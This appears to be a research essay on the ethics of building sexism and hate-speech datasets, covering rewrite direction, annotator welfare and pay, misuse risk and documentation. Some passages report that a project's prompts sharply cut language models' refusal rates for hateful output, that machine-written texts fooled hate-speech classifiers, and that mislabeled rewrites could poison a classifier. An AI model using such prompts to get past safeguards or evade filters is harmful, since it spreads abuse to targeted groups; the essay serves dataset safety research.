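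This is good evidence for keeping training data up to date. It is weaker evidence for inventing abuse, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare their texts with 540 real posts or test the harmless half alone. People can also only invent the kinds of hate they know about. Vidgen and colleagues sent their annotators to hateful forums to learn what current hate looked like, but a team that has found such a forum could label its posts instead of imitating them.

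The remaining argument is that removing abuse still exposes workers to it. Samory and colleagues' raters judged 1,778 messages sexist, and five people read each one, for a total of 8,890 readings. Editors then had to study a sexist message to produce each of their 2,247 rewrites.

Flips to harmful would have meant more abuse for checkers to read as well as more for writers to compose. If five people check each flip, a thousand successful flips to harmful would add about 5,000 readings of new abuse, while successful flips to harmless would add none. The choice of direction therefore affects checkers at least as much as writers in the number of abusive texts they see.

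### Whether composing abuse is worse than reading it

Plenty of evidence shows that reading abuse for a living can be harmful. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) lists the problems that earlier research found among content moderators, including nightmares, depression, anxiety, substance use disorders and suicide. Many moderators see far worse things than sexist tweets, including images of child sexual abuse, so these findings probably overstate the danger of a rewriting task. But they show that a team can't assume reading abuse is safe.

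The closest evidence on writing abuse comes from red-teaming, in which people try to make an AI system produce harmful output so that its developers can fix the problem. For *AURA* (2024), researchers interviewed red-teamers and other people who work with harmful content. They found moral injury, the distress of having acted against one's own values or seen others violate them. It came from making models produce harmful output as well as from looking at harmful material. Workers could feel worse about themselves as they got better at producing such output.

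One red-teamer in the study, who worked from a prepared list of prompts, still read the same kind of material but found it reassuring to be able to think "okay, I didn't come up with this." *When Testing AI Tests Us* also argues that playing a role and creating distressing content with a model carries risks that moderators do not face.

These are interviews and arguments, so they don't show how common the problem is or how severe it is compared with the effects of reading abuse. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites research in which red-teamers, moderators and people who label data faced similar psychological difficulties. It also notes that red-teamers succeed by finding increasingly harmful material, which has no close parallel in editing single sentences.

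Changing "not as tall as men" to "not as smart as men" is quick and probably less upsetting than coaxing a chatbot into describing violence. But an editor writes the sexist sentence personally, whereas a red-teamer can attribute the output to the machine. Knowing that the work serves a good purpose may not protect editors enough, since the red-teamers in *AURA* were also working to make systems safer.

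Writing abuse may cause guilt that reading it does not. This is a good reason for caution, but there is no good evidence that an hour of writing sexist edits does more harm overall than an hour of reading sexist tweets. A worker who reads abuse all day could easily be worse off than one who writes a few abusive sentences.

The effect may also depend on who writes the abuse. Of Vidgen and colleagues' twenty annotators, 65% were women and 55% had been targets of online abuse. In the last round, each annotator specialised in one target group and studied online communities hostile to it. Members of a group may know best how others attack it, but writing those attacks could also hurt them most. The paper describes how the annotators were protected, but does not report how they felt during the project or afterwards.

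### Pay and protection

Samory and colleagues say that 6 cents a rating came to a fair hourly wage, but they don't say whether the 20 cents they paid for an edit did. If an edit took one to three minutes, a worker would have earned between $4 and $12 an hour. The edits were small, so they may have taken less time. The qualification test warned workers that the tasks might contain sexism and swear words.

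Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour, well above the local living wage of £10.85, including for time spent in training and meetings. They followed published guidance on protecting and monitoring annotators' wellbeing, and supervisors could notice at the daily meetings if someone was struggling. They kept the team small partly because such training and protection take so much effort.

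*HarmPot* (2024) describes stricter limits in a project that labelled Indian social media posts by their potential to cause violence. Annotators could read no more than 200 texts a week, had access to counselling, and attended a compulsory weekly meeting to talk about what they had read. The team avoided crowdsourcing and outside contractors so that it could put these measures in place.

Crowdsourcing can offer some protection too. In *NaturalAdversaries*, Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) had a language model write texts to fool a hate-speech classifier and asked crowdworkers to judge them. The workers had to consent, saw a warning before any examples, and received contact details for a crisis line.

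| Project | Workers | Task | Pay | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samory and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Rate messages and remove sexism | 6 cents a rating, 20 cents an edit | Content warning |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 20 trained annotators | Write texts, edit them in both directions and check them | £16 an hour | Wellbeing guidance and monitoring, daily meetings |
| *HarmPot* | In-house annotators | Label potentially dangerous posts | Not stated | Weekly limit, counselling, weekly group meeting |
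| Gabriel and colleagues | Crowdworkers experienced with hate speech | Judge machine-written texts | About $10 to $16 an hour | Consent, content warning, crisis line |

In the first two projects, the task that looks more harmful came with much better working conditions. A content warning lets people decline the work, but doesn't help someone who becomes distressed while doing it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* points out that crowdworkers and volunteers get only the support that the organisers choose to provide. Whether workers get regular supervision or only a warning could affect their welfare more than the direction of the edits.

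Well-supervised annotators can still have a heavy workload. Ten of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators worked for twelve weeks and another ten joined for the last four, which makes 160 person-weeks. They wrote 41,255 texts, or about 260 a week each, of which about 140 were hateful, and they also checked one another's work. Under the *HarmPot* rules, an annotator would have reached the weekly limit before finishing that week's texts.

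At a limit of 200 ratings a week, the 20,390 ratings of unedited messages that Samory and colleagues collected would take 102 person-weeks. A real advantage of crowdsourcing is that a large crowd can share this reading so that nobody sees much of it. But researchers can limit only their own task, and they can't know whether a worker then labels violent videos for someone else.

### What a published dataset adds for a misuser

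Vidgen and colleagues consider whether someone could misuse their work to train a program that writes hate speech, or study the texts and classifiers for ways to get hate past moderation. They think both are unlikely to do much harm, because a dataset of this size and composition could not produce a powerful enough generator, and because earlier research had already established the weaknesses they report. In their view, the benefits outweigh the small remaining risk.

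The first part of this reply is stronger for the rewrites than for the rest of the collection, because annotators wrote them without seeing the classifier's response. That makes the rewrites less useful as a guide to evading filters.

Later work complicates the argument about size. Gabriel and colleagues used texts from the same collection and had a small version of GPT-2 write new examples designed to fool a classifier. People judged about 70% of the results natural. The two versions of the method fooled the target classifier 30% and 21% of the time, and another classifier 55% and 36%. Not all of the examples were hateful, and the purpose was to find weaknesses for developers to fix, but the results suggest that a modest dataset and a modest model can produce text that sometimes evades a filter.

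A person with bad intentions already had easier methods. TextFooler, a program that replaces important words in a message with similar ones, fooled the two classifiers 69% and 59% of the time in the same tests, though people found its output less natural.

Today, a misuser doesn't need a dataset. PersonaHate's eight language models, all publicly available, produced 109,788 hateful texts, about five times as many as Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote. Each model took between 3 and 23 hours to answer all its requests. When people judged a sample of the project's texts, both hateful and harmless, they thought a human had written 59% of them. A few thousand harmless texts rewritten by hand to be harmful would add little to what a misuser can already get from models like these.

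Zhang and colleagues make this argument in their paper's ethics statement. They say the ability to generate hate speech already existed, but accept that packaging it into a method that works at scale may add to the risk of misuse. They promise to set terms of responsible use and not to provide an open interface for generating hate. They limit the release of the training data to a representative subset and say they will remove sensitive parts of the prompts where necessary.

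The prompts may be more useful than the texts to someone who wants to misuse the work. GPT-4o-mini refused 96.2% of direct requests for statements about the groups, but only 29.5% of requests that used the project's prompts. For Claude 3 Haiku, refusals fell from 100% to 87.7%. The paper prints the general form of the prompt, so withholding most of the texts does little to hide what gets around the models' safeguards. A team that uses a model to turn harmless texts into harmful ones should think as carefully about publishing its prompts as about publishing the results.

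Rewriting abusive text to make it harmless carries some of the same risks as writing new abuse. If a dataset pairs each sexist message with a harmless version, anyone can swap the two columns and train a model to turn harmless text into sexist text. The published originals are also real abuse, some of it aimed at real people. Sen and colleagues warn that such data can again hurt the people it refers to.

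They also warn that people can use augmentation to poison a classifier by adding training examples designed to make it misbehave. Flips to harmless would suit this purpose well, because someone could submit stereotypes that are still sexist, label them as successful edits, and teach the classifier to let similar messages through. Having people check the labels helps prevent this, whereas leaving out flips to harmful does not.

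### Ways to avoid or limit new writing

Before writing new abuse, a team that needs more abusive examples can look for existing ones. Vidgen and colleagues' collection has 2,192 hateful texts about women. However, many are not rewrites, and someone would have to read the texts and relabel those that don't fit the team's own definition of sexism.

The team can also look for real sexist posts on the subjects that its classifier wrongly treats as harmless, and pair each with a similar harmless post. The training data then has both labels for the same subject without anyone writing new abuse. The two posts will differ in many more words than a rewrite and its original, so they show less precisely what makes one of them sexist.

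Finding real abuse can also be very expensive. If 1% of posts about cooking are sexist, raters would have to read about 100 to find one, which would cost $30 at Samory and colleagues' rates, compared with 50 cents to write and check one. Searching for suspicious phrases would be much cheaper but could create new shortcuts for the classifier. Using real posts also exposes the people they mention, whereas an invented sentence about women in general need not name anybody.

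If real examples are too scarce, a small trained team can write the rest. If each person handles at most 200 texts a week, and each text needs one writer and two checkers, rewriting 1,000 harmless texts as harmful ones would take 15 person-weeks. A small team makes supervision possible, but the same people should write the rewrites in both directions, so that the classifier doesn't learn to predict the label from their writing habits.

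Researchers could also have a language model rewrite harmless text as harmful and pay people only to check the results. Workers could then tell themselves, like the red-teamer with the prepared list, that they hadn't come up with the words. Sen and colleagues, who had ChatGPT write hateful text in 2023, justify this on the grounds that they labelled the text as hateful and used it only to make classifiers more reliable.

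This approach replaces writing with more reading, since people have to check the failed drafts as well as the good ones. Automatic judges could reduce the amount of reading. In PersonaHate, human annotators agreed with the judges on 93% of the texts that all six labeled hateful and 96% of those that none did. A team could have people read a sample of the texts the judges agree on and all of the texts they disagree on. The judges might do worse on small edits, though, where a single word can decide the label.

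The benefit could also be small. Training on 150 of Gabriel and colleagues' machine-written examples raised a classifier's macro F1 on HateCheck only from 55.0 to 56.7. The examples were very few and were not minimal edits, so the result is only a reason not to assume that any difficult machine-written text will help a lot.

A team can restrict access to the texts it flips to harmful, whoever writes them. Sen and colleagues released only identifiers and edit-type labels for the texts they had analysed in 2021. A team could do the same, or give the full texts only to researchers who sign an agreement. Restricting access makes casual misuse harder, but it doesn't help the people who wrote and checked the abuse, and it makes wrong labels harder for others to find.

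If a team releases the harmless half of its data and withholds the harmful half, most people will train on the harmless half alone. Their classifiers will have all the weaknesses of one-directional augmentation that the team worked to avoid. Releasing a classifier trained on both halves would help people who only need a working program, but not those who want to train their own.

For most teams, reusing existing abuse is the best place to start, because it creates no new abuse. If that leaves a clear gap, having models draft new examples and well-paid, supervised people check them seems preferable to asking people to write abuse, provided the models will do it and enough of the drafts are good. If the models won't, having a small trained team write the examples is defensible. Asking anonymous crowdworkers to write sexist text for 20 cents apiece is much harder to justify, since the researcher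 can't see how the work affects them and has no proof that it will improve the classifier.

### What to disclose

Users of a dataset need to know which choice its creators made. Direction affects which errors a classifier is likely to make, but a file of texts and labels may not reveal it. Here is what a short disclosure could look like for the sexism rewrites that Sen and colleagues used, with BERT's error rates on outside posts that contain a gendered word:

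| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Direction | Sexist to non-sexist only |
| Reason for the direction | None given in the paper that introduced the rewrites |
| Share of sexist texts without rewrites | 43.6% |
| Share of sexist texts with rewrites | 33.0% if all 912 are added, 50% with the usual substitution |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 16% without rewrites, 37% with them |
| Sexist posts missed | 64% without rewrites, 33% with them |

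A team that does not rewrite harmless text as abuse should say why, so that later researchers can judge whether they may do it. If the team wanted to protect its workers, a better-supported team could add such examples in good conscience. If it objected to creating abuse at all, generating the examples by machine would not resolve the objection. A team that simply ran out of money should say so too.

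The documentation has to report the two error rates separately, because macro F1 rises in this example even though wrongful flags more than double. If the rewrites go in both directions, it should also give how many were made in each direction and what share of them failed the human check. A single failure rate can hide a problem that mainly affects one class.

The data statement that Vidgen and colleagues published is a good model for the rest. It covers the purpose of the collection, the language, the dates, and the annotators' age, sex, education, nationality and ethnicity. Their dataset also records which annotator wrote each text, so other researchers can test whether a classifier has learned one person's style. The *HarmPot* team plans to publish each annotator's labels instead of a single agreed label. Doing the same for rewrites would let users remove edits that annotators disagreed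 about.

Documentation should also state what workers earned, how much abuse they read or wrote each week, and what support they had. It would also be useful to report how many asked for help or left early, if the team is large enough that nobody could be identified.
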